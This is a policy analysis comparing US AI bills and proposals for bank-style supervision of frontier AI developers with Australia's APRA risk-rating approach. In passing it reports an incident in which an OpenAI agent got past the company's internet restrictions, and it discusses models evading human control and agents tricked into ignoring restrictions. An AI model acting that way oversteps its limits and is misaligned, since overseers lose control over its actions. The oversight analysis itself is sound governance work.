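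*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also counts money spent on security and evaluation toward a developer's total. A developer that had spent $9.8 billion on training could therefore become "very large" by spending another $200 million on protecting its models. The drafting is defensible, because few companies would cut their security to avoid a verifier, and excluding this spending would tempt them to relabel other costs as security or evaluation. Still, including it shows that the test measures a company's resources more than its danger to others.

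The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could only raise the thresholds. Raising them would deal with the threshold creep that troubled APRA, but it wouldn't help if a small, efficient model turned out to be dangerous, which OpenAI's o1-mini suggested might happen.

#### What the verifiers would judge

The duty on very large developers comes closest, of anything in these texts, to requiring a judgement of how well a company manages risk. An independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It could see unredacted records at any time. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the Trahan release, welcomed the prospect of "actual insight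 into labs-as-entities and their internal deployments".

The July bill defines the acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore accept a greater chance of disaster from a model that promised to speed up medical research than from one that wrote advertisements, even if both developers had identical safeguards. A bank supervisor such as APRA doesn't give a bank a better risk score for making useful loans. Weighing benefits may make sense when deciding whether to allow a model, but it makes it harder to compare how well two companies protect the public.

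The verifier's answer would also have few consequences unless a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier would then have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring the order could cost the developer $10 million a day for each violation.

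APRA's supervisors can take several steps between routine contact and closing a bank. The summary of the July bill includes fines for developers who break its rules, but no similar range of steps for those whose safeguards are merely poor. A verifier could choose to examine a weak developer more closely, but then a private firm hired by the developer would decide how closely to supervise it.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports using private firms, argues that they have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that competition gives them a reason to do the job well. But competition for clients can also reward leniency. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this, since they would have Congress's audit office report every year on the verifiers' independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing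 another framework that relied on private assessors, argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The small number of developers makes that argument fairly strong.

#### Room for rules on use

The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for frontier developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. That would have affected all three state laws. But the bill expressly preserved state rules on how businesses and other users deploy AI, as well as laws that protect children. So at least one detailed bill combines developer oversight with use-based regulation, and its sponsors apparently saw no conflict between them.

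Trahan released a revised version on November 19. Hashim and colleagues report that it sets a federal minimum that states can exceed and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors without human help. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the revision. LegiScan lists the original bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

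### Licences and resident evaluators

The other two bills would give the government more control over individual models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say it would require federal approval before an advanced model is released, with outside verifiers doing the assessments. They see it as codifying the administration's current practice. A licence is either granted or refused for each model, so a developer that barely passes gets the same permission as one that passes easily. Officials might habitually ask more of a company with a bad record, but that would not amount to grading it.

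The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published as a discussion draft, comes closer to prudential supervision in its methods. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, much as American bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks all year, and would test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The act would also impose civil penalties and let states set stronger protections, according to the sponsors' November statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

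Hashim and colleagues highlight a power that no earlier bill contained. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which might in effect prohibit fully automated AI research.

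APRA has a similar power to restrict a bank's growth, and generally uses it when the bank is in trouble. If CAISI used its power in the same way, slowing developers whose safeguards had not kept up with their models, the SAFE AI Act would produce something like APRA's stages without a formal rating. CAISI could equally apply one limit to every developer. Officials would make that choice, and a published scale would make it easier for developers to predict and for courts to check.

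Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, though the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators might not start work until the middle of 2028.

### Where the instruments differentiate

| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | More scrutiny for greater impact? | More scrutiny for worse risk management? |
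|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | One step, at $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | The same step | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 | The same step | No, but an auditor checks compliance |
| Federal release reviews | Operating | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In committee; sponsor has since revised it | Three classes, by revenue and spending | Only when catastrophe is imminent |
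| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Decides model by model | At the regulator's discretion |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Decides model by model | At the regulator's discretion |

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the July bill, said it "recognizes that not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill distinguishes a start-up from Google, but it does less to distinguish between the companies that matter most, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly all be "very large". APRA has the same difficulty with Australia's biggest banks, which differ little in how much harm they could do. It therefore also assesses each bank's risks and assigns it a stage, which the AI laws do not do for developers.

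OpenAI's September incident, in which an agent got past the company's internet restrictions, illustrates the difference. The July bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, so the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security might well have received a report. But unless officials found an imminent catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have stayed in the same class, with the same duties as competitors whose restrictions had held.

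## What do proposals for bank-style supervision of AI developers contain?

The bills in Congress would classify developers mainly by size. Several researchers and one advocacy group want officials to supervise developers more like banks, by staying in regular contact with each one and judging how well it controls the dangers of its work. None of them proposes rating a whole company on both impact and probability, as APRA does. But their proposals include many parts of such a system, and one proposal scores individual AI models in a similar way.

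### Whom to cover and what to ask of them

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a spending trigger, illustratively $1 billion a year, to determine which companies a law covers. A company that spent $1.1 billion would fall under the same law as one that spent $50 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open, describing several options without endorsing any. A light version of the law might only require developers to disclose their riskiest activities. A intermediate version might require a developer to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to bring in independent safety auditors before an especially risky decision. A heavy version might copy nuclear regulation, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

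Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at fixed intervals. Many laws instead require a disclosure whenever a company releases a new model, but "new" is hard to define because developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. In each regular report, a developer would disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any model it was training, storing or using. It would also report any decision made between reports that was likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous. APRA collects data from banks on a similar schedule, whether or not they have launched a product.

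They also warn against a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous behaviour, because developers would then have a reason not to look for it. A rating could create the same incentive if every bad test result made a developer's rating worse. To avoid this, officials would have to treat a lack of testing as a bad sign too.

The hardest case Ball and Ramakrishnan consider is a world in which companies well behind the frontier can also build very dangerous models. If there were only a few such companies, they think a second set of company-level rules might work, but they doubt the number would stay small for long. Governments might then consider restricting who can possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They recommend only one measure without such reservations,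 which is a large investment in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

### Watching a company continuously

Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argues that governments should give officials a bank supervisor's discretion only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the government's aims, those aims matter more than the risks of such discretion, and supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. It is hard to be sure that no other kind of regulation would work, because the first state laws on transparency and audits are too new to judge.

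Wills proposes that supervisors start by collecting regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and sharing good practices between companies. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They could also arrange the order of releases so that institutions critical to public safety had time to adapt to a new capability before everyone could use it.

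Wills expects officials to supervise a company less closely if it is open with them and responds to their concerns. This is a form of risk-based supervision. But he doesn't propose a rating scale, so a developer that suddenly received twice as many visits would have to ask its supervisors why.

Bennett, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, develops Wills's argument into what he calls "dedicated continuous supervision". Officials would monitor developers all the time, and each team would concentrate on one company for long enough to understand it. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people, far fewer than the 656 staff APRA had in 2019.

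Most of the supervisors' work would be routine, such as reading frequent reports, checking automated data and meeting the company's staff. Occasionally they would examine one subject in depth. Bennett would have them start with the developer's process for managing risk and investigate further if something looked wrong, for instance by trying to repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result. He thinks they should be able to see any evidence that the company's own safety team relies on. That could include the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, logs of its output, versions of the model without its usual refusals, and sometimes the model's internal workings.

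He thinks supervisors would seldom need to see the algorithms used in training, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about the theft of these algorithms, but the two positions are compatible because an official can check who has access to the algorithms, and how the company guards them, without seeing them.

Bennett gives several reasons why AI suits this treatment:

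- Companies can learn to satisfy a predictable report without becoming safer, and find it harder to prepare for a supervisor who may ask anything.
- Developers are complicated organisations whose technology nobody fully understands.
- Conditions can change between scheduled examinations, especially while a company trains a model or uses it internally.
- The possible harm is large enough to justify the cost.
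- Only three to six American companies are at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear power plants.

The strongest argument is about timing. Northern Rock failed well before its next major review, and a developer can change its models much faster than a bank can change its loans. Bennett admits that the comparison is limited, because politics may explain why banks and nuclear plants get such close attention, and because both industries have accepted measures of danger that AI lacks. He thinks the lack of an agreed measure favours flexible supervision over fixed rules. It does, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the supervisors' judgements.

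Bennett would consider dividing dangerous developers into classes with different levels of supervision if their number grew. This is the closest he comes to APRA's impact tiers.

He doesn't think officials need to work permanently inside the companies, which is what the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose. British bank supervisors generally don't have desks at the banks they oversee. He would send officials to an AI developer's offices mainly to study a model's internal workings, so that the government didn't have to keep its own copy of the model.

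In May 2026, two Wharton School professors also recommended bank supervision as a model for overseeing AI. Their opinion article, as quoted in the blog post *Experts Everywhere* (2026), suggests that industry fees could pay for an AI supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily political pressure. The blogger replies that supervisors missed basic errors at Signature and other banks that failed, and that the government is bad at keeping secrets. The bank failures are a fair warning, though the studies of heavily supervised American banks suggest that closer supervision helps on average. The secrecy objection is stronger, because a thief who stole a frontier model from a supervisor could use it immediately.

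### Judging a company against a standard

Discretion lets officials respond to surprises, but it doesn't give them or the company an agreed standard for what is good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, tries to supply one in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The proposal would cover any developer that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has no revenue condition, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing.

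Each developer would publish a safety framework. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows it (a compliance examination) and whether it meets minimum federal standards (an adequacy examination). The adequacy examination would close the loophole in the Illinois audit, which mainly checks compliance. ARI would eventually let private firms do some of the compliance work, but never judge adequacy.

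The framework would have to cover five dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act outside human control. For each, the developer would explain how it measures the danger, what result would make it act, and when it would tell the government. The regulator would update the minimum standards periodically and could never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

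If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next round. This might reward a careful company by making its rivals catch up. It might also make a company reluctant to demonstrate an expensive safeguard that it would then have to keep.

ARI would have one group of officials test the models and another examine how the company works. It bases the second group on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks. Both are useful because testing can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, and examining the company can show that it never tested the model.

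ARI treats the automation of AI research as a special case because it could make every other danger grow faster than the regulator can update its standards. Developers would file confidential figures every quarter, including how much of their computing power is used for research without human direction and what share of the results a person checks. They would have four business days to report a major change. The figures would let a supervisor learn about internal deployment long before there was anything to release.

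The government would phase in private verifiers if enough good ones existed. At first, it would do every examination itself. Later, a developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each kind of danger. In the last phase, the government would choose a second verifier for each kind. Officials would still do some of the work themselves, partly to keep their skills up. Developers would pay the verifiers' fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could depend on one client for too much of its income. These protections would address much of the concern about the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, whom developers would hire directly.

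In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use for 72 hours, and would have to ask a court for more time. Otherwise, they would mainly judge whether a developer meets the standard. An incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination. ARI gives officials a firm basis for judging a developer's risk management but doesn't use the result to set the intensity of supervision, so a developer that barely passed would face the same scheduled examinations as one that passed easily.

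### Weaknesses that several developers share

Suppose someone finds a way to make one developer's AI agent ignore its restrictions, and the same trick works on two rivals' agents. Each company might treat it as a minor fault and fix it without urgency, not knowing that the others were vulnerable. A supervisor who examined the companies separately could also miss that they shared the fault and treat it as minor.

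Before 2008, bank supervisors concentrated on the soundness of individual banks and paid too little attention to dangers that many banks shared. Governments have since added "macro-prudential" measures, which address risk across the whole financial system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts several of these measures to the models that developers use internally.

He lists ways weaknesses could spread between developers. Companies may build on the same model designs, train on overlapping data, rent computers from the same provider, rely on the same safety tests or hire one another's staff. A central office would look for patterns that no single company could see from its own records, such as two developers falling to the same kind of attack within a reporting period, or several models reaching a dangerous ability at about the same time.

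Bennett is less worried about dangers from interactions between different companies' AI agents, which he considers very speculative and would leave for later. But Mehta's simplest examples require only that the agents share a weakness, not that they interact, and shared weaknesses are a familiar problem in ordinary software.

#### Getting warnings to people who can act

The first part of Mehta's system is a warning network. Developers' own test teams, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs that a model was evading control. A central office would pass each report to a group of specialists in cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would prepare responses in advance, such as cutting a model's network access, and would be independent of the developer that sent the report.

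Mehta suggests that two parts of the US Commerce Department could run the network, with CAISI doing the technical work. Neither can currently force companies to report incidents, so he would start with a voluntary pilot. A voluntary network would help developers that want to warn their rivals, but it would probably miss the incidents that companies most want to hide.

#### Scoring the models

The second part uses three scores to decide how tightly a developer must control each internal model. One estimates how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

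potential damage = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers from 0 to 1. A model that can use many tools for long periods without supervision gets a high autonomy score, and one connected to many people or systems gets a high reach score.

In Mehta's worked example, a developer uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a research agent. Mehta scores its autonomy at 0.70 and its reach at 0.15, because it has only about 400 users, though the code it writes can flow into other systems. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3.2 × 10^25. But the developer hasn't fully disclosed what the agent can do, so the autonomy score might be as high as 0.85 and the reach score as high as 0.25. Using those higher figures, Mehta gets 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the model above his illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest controls.

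Mehta's rule is a good answer to the circular problem in PAIRS, where good scores led to lighter scrutiny. Under the rule, a developer's score worsens when officials lack information about it, so the developer can improve its score by letting them see more.

The next score measures how thoroughly people have tested the model by trying to make it misbehave. An hour of testing counts for more if the tester is independent and has fuller access to the model. Mehta's example gives these figures:

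| Testers | Hours worked | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model has 588 of the 1,000 counted hours it needs. The developer could make up the difference with about 1,400 more hours from its own staff, even if they found nothing new. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests, which would help, but the score would still measure effort better than safety.

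The last score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The example model scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. It keeps refusing simple harmful requests but becomes less reliable on long tasks. With poor results on all three scores, the developer would have to isolate the agent from most outside systems and stop giving it to more users. It would also have to prevent the agent from writing to the shared code until an independent audit is complete. The numbers are illustrative, and Mehta hasn't tested the system on a real developer.

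These scores come closer to APRA's approach than anything else in the proposals. The damage score is a rough measure of impact, and the other two bear on how likely the model is to go wrong. But because they rate a model, they would not directly reflect problems at the developer, such as careless hiring or the quiet closure of its safety committee. At company level, Mehta would let officials designate a laboratory as "systemically important" if its failure or compromise could have wide consequences, which would bring stricter requirements. He bases the designation on the rules for the world's most important banks. It reflects a company's impact but includes no matching assessment of how well the company is run.

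The damage score also has a technical flaw. Mehta measures autonomy and reach against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If a rival produced a much more autonomous agent, an existing model's score would fall, even though the model would be as dangerous as before. APRA's use of market shares to measure impact had a similar drawback.

#### Tightening controls for everyone

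Mehta would also tighten the controls on all the leading developers when AI capabilities were advancing unusually fast, and relax them in calmer periods. APRA can do something similar with the multiplier in its SRI Model, which changes the results for a whole industry. Mehta's main signal would be the growth of the leading developers' combined damage scores. Because autonomy and reach are measured relative to the frontier, that growth might not reflect a jump in autonomy across the industry. Supervisors would probably have to rely mostly on his two other signals, the crossing of danger thresholds and progress on tests of AI agents.

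Mehta acknowledges that not everything carries over from banking. A developer has no balance sheet of dangerous capabilities for an auditor to check, and no market continuously puts a price on its chance of causing a disaster. AI can change within weeks. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs short of cash, but there is no equivalent rescue once a harmful AI system has spread. He says precise-looking scores could therefore give false assurance, and that pilot exercises should test them before anyone relies on them.

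### Letting the industry run its own supervisor

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a frontier AI body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and wanted it running by the end of the year. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In Hassabis's proposal, an independent group of technical experts would oversee the testing of models, and the industry would provide the money and computing power, according to Yang's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

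The Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (July 20, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

An earlier Lawfare article identifies an existing industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, as a possible starting point. Every major American developer except xAI belongs to this voluntary group, but it has no legal authority or government oversight.

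*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body to supervise AI developers. Membership would be compulsory for developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The body's staff would write rules and examine how developers choose data, train models and monitor them afterwards. Models would have to pass safety tests even if they were meant only for internal use. A government supervisor would approve the rules and could write its own if the body's were inadequate. Companies could appeal against decisions, eventually to a federal court.

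Thomas prefers a private body to an ordinary agency for two main reasons. A private body could pay engineers around $1 million a year, which he thinks Congress would never allow for civil servants. It would also have some independence from politics, because the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will but couldn't dismiss the board of a private nonprofit. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency most of the same advantages, but says it never has.

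Under Thomas's proposal, foreign developers would have no vote on the rules, and American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after it had passed the required tests. The government would keep a register of approved open-weight models, and any business that offered one to users would have to declare that it hadn't weakened the model's safeguards. These rules would extend supervision beyond the few American companies covered by Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, though Thomas admits that a determined individual could still obtain an unapproved model.

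#### Who pays, and who decides

Financial firms often pay for their public supervisors, so funding alone isn't a sufficient reason to object to a watchdog that its industry pays for and helps to run. It matters more whether a company can threaten to withhold the money, choose the people in charge or write the rules to suit itself.

Thomas would fund the body by charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. He thinks this would reduce any single developer's influence. It would work less well with Google, which is both a leading developer and a large seller of computing power. But he would have Congress set upper and lower limits on the charge, so Google couldn't easily cut the body's funding.

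Thomas would also give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public members and 10 from the industry. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* would give every member company a seat, but Thomas prefers to have the companies elect fewer representatives, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules in its own favour. A new independent member would need the support of both the existing independent members and the industry's representatives. This should select people whom developers respect, but it also lets the industry block candidates it considers too strict.

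*Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026), a Roosevelt Institute article, accepts only a narrow role for self-regulation and says it can't replace public oversight. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* is more favourable but sets similar limits. It says a private body could test models and recommend action, but the government should make the final decision on whether a company may release a model. The body's members also shouldn't decide which companies the rules cover.

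Supporters of self-regulation reply that technology companies already influence every kind of regulation through lobbying, and that a formal body would at least make this influence visible. That is true, but the companies could still have more influence inside the body than they have through lobbying. Thomas adds that each developer will want the body to enforce the rules against its rivals. That incentive might help enforce a rule that one company finds much harder to follow than the others do, but not a safeguard that all of them would rather avoid, such as a long pause in training.

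### What the proposals take from finance

The proposals differ most in how they would treat two developers that both fall under the rules:

| Proposal | Taken from finance | Difference made by impact | Difference made by risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Rules for companies rather than products | In or out, by spending | Left open |
| Wills | Access to information, with discretion to act | In or out, for example by compute | At officials' discretion |
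| Bennett | A permanent team for each company | Possible classes if numbers grow | At officials' discretion |
| ARI | Standing examiners and quarterly filings | In or out, by compute and spending | Meets the standard or doesn't |
| Mehta | Extra protection against system-wide risk | A special class for the most important developers, and a damage score for each model | Two scores for each model, none for the developer |
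| Thomas | An industry body under government supervision | In or out, mainly by compute | Closer monitoring of repeat offenders |

The proposals most often borrow bank supervisors' access to private information. All except Ball and Ramakrishnan's, which leaves the duties open, would let someone outside the company see its unpublished information. They would also let officials respond in ways ranging from informal advice to an order to stop, which is a wider range than the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have.

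The proposals leave out the step at which APRA turns its findings about an institution into a stage with an expected response. Mehta has such a step for models, but the other proposals mostly rely on officials to decide how serious a company's weaknesses are and what to do about them. The omission is understandable, because a supervisor of five developers doesn't need a score to divide up its staff, and the proposals focus more on giving officials access to the companies.

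Supervisors were already examining Silicon Valley Bank, but many of their findings were still unresolved when it failed. Unlike SOARS, which set a time limit for Mandated Improvement, none of the proposals limits how long an AI developer could remain under closer supervision with a serious weakness unfixed.

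## What would impact mean for an AI developer?

By 2018 APRA was calculating a bank's impact mainly from its liabilities, most of which the bank owes to depositors and other lenders. They could lose money if the bank fails, so the liabilities in its accounts give a rough idea of the damage. An AI developer also has liabilities, such as bonds and long contracts for computing power, but these show only what its creditors and suppliers could lose. The people a dangerous model could harm most may never have dealt with its developer, and the developer's accounts don't measure what they could lose.

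American officials faced this problem in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Such a model can help both people who repair software and people who attack it. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, a speech she gave as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Bowman (2026) recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the largest banks together to discuss the model. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them sending money. A bank could have that worry even if it were neither a customer of Anthropic nor a lender to it.

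Developer failure is therefore better defined as severe harm to others arising from a developer's models, security or conduct, whether or not the company stays solvent. The SRI Model goes some way towards this, since APRA counts imprudent behaviour and operational disruptions as well as outright failure.

A developer can harm outsiders when a model they depend on stops working, or when a working model does damage, for example after someone steals it. APRA's indicators measure the first kind of harm much better than the second.

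### Applying APRA's six indicators

APRA sets an institution's impact tier by its size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity, critical functions and resolvability.

The obvious measures of a developer's **size** are its revenue, users, research budget and computing power. The company has all these figures, and must publish some of them if it is listed. But the measures can rank developers very differently. A laboratory that trains enormous models and sells almost nothing is small by revenue and large by computing power. Bank supervisors rarely have this problem, because a bank's assets and liabilities are two sides of the same balance sheet. When APRA switched from one to the other, the order of the banks probably changed very little.

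For a bank, **interconnectedness** means its ties to other institutions. A developer's equivalent is the number of organisations that use its models, directly or inside somebody else's product. Britain has some data on this from a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022, and 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material. However, only about 7% of systems had that rating, and ten firms accounted for 43% of the systems reported, so these figures may not describe a typical firm.

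An outside supplier needn't be a frontier developer either. The 2024 edition of the survey had a more direct measure, summarised in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). The top three suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, compared with 73% for cloud computing. At least at that time, financial firms were spreading their business more widely among model providers than among cloud companies.

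Firms may also depend on a model without knowing it. In the 2026 survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the supplier. A supervisor who could question developers and the companies that resell their models would probably identify these dependencies better than one who could question only the banks.

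**Substitutability** is whether others could take over an institution's services. A business can in principle replace one AI model with another fairly quickly, but it may have spent months adapting its software and tests to the first one. APRA (2026) examined AI at a selection of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees in late 2025. It reported that some depended heavily on a single provider for several uses, and that few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would switch. Their contracts often included little about audits, changes to the model or notice of incidents.

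A rehearsed switch would therefore be better evidence than a list of competing products. The American government also created an unplanned test when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days in June 2026. A supervisor could learn a lot by asking Anthropic's customers how they managed.

Substitutability can understate a developer's impact when the concern is danger. If five developers sell models that can find serious software flaws, customers can easily replace any one model, which suggests that its developer has a low impact, even though the model remains just as useful to an attacker.

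A bank has high **complexity** if it has many subsidiaries, products and countries of operation, which make problems harder to find and fix. For an AI developer, a supervisor could count its models and the tools and outside systems its AI agents can access. Developers presumably have most of this information, though perhaps not in one place. The count could still mislead, because a company with one model and a simple structure may not understand why the model behaves as it does. There is no agreed unit for measuring that kind of complexity.

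The **critical functions** indicator measures whether people rely on an institution for something they can't easily do without, such as payments. A supervisor would want to know which payment systems, hospitals or power networks would struggle without a developer's models. APRA found that many institutions were trying out or introducing AI in loan processing, claims, fraud prevention and software engineering, and it expects a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation. A developer may not know that a customer is using its model for a critical operation, so officials would need information from both. They would also need to look beyond customers, because a criminal could use a model to stop a payment system whose operator had never bought any AI.

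**Resolvability** is how easily the authorities could close an institution safely. If a developer became insolvent, somebody would have to keep the service running while customers moved elsewhere, and somebody would have to guard the model weights, which creditors might regard as the company's most valuable property. Officials could ask developers for plans covering both, much as APRA asks banks for recovery plans. Such plans would help officials close a developer in an orderly way, but they wouldn't help with a model that had already escaped or caused a disaster, since closing the company wouldn't undo the harm.

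### Critical suppliers to banks

Financial regulators in Britain and the EU already single out some technology companies because so many financial firms depend on them. They can do this without the companies' balance sheets.

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", usually on the regulators' recommendation. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four in July 2026, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

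Members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee had called for the government to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England pointed to work by a group of public and private bodies on several risks, including firms' reliance on a few model providers.

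The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that officials began choosing critical suppliers with data from these registers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* describes how they then considered each supplier's importance to the system, how easily firms could replace it, how concentrated the market was and what services it provided. These criteria are close to several of APRA's. In November 2025 the three European authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the big cloud companies, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

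Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, but officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps direct oversight under DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, though there is no timetable. Their interest is understandable, because official oversight might reassure banks deciding whether to buy from them. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) gives a similar account of the meeting.

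Under DORA, officials can demand information, inspect a supplier, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose fines. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, add that some companies on DORA's third-party list are EU subsidiaries and that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Regulators would face the same difficulty with an American AI developer that had only a sales office in Europe.

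Both regimes show that officials can judge a technology company's impact from customers' records and a few published criteria. But they concentrate on the financial sector's dependence on the company. British oversight covers the resilience of services to financial firms, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that designation isn't the same as authorisation. Google is a frontier developer, yet its place on the British list gives officials no general power over how it trains its models. If Britain designated Anthropic on the same terms, officials could ask whether its service to banks would survive a power cut, but they would have much less scope to ask whether the same model could help someone attack a bank.

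APRA's April letter covers both banks' dependence on AI suppliers and cyber threats from models such as Mythos. APRA expects institutions to trace their AI supply chains to their suppliers' own suppliers, and itself plans some "AI supplier engagement". For now, it can penalise a bank that manages these risks badly, but it can't require the AI developer to do anything.

### Three kinds of impact that the indicators miss

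Officials should measure a developer's most dangerous capability separately. They could ask what harm the developer's strongest model could do if a criminal controlled it or if it acted against instructions, and test the model on cyber attacks, biological weapons and evasion of human control. The most dangerous model matters more for this measure than the average one, because a company with 20 harmless models and one Mythos has roughly the same potential for harm as a company with Mythos alone.

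A model that only a developer's staff use may help train its successors or write the company's security software. Such internal deployment is easy to overlook because no customers depend on the model. Officials could get some of the data they need from the risk summaries that California already requires and the quarterly figures on automated research that ARI proposes. They would also need to know which internal systems each model can change.

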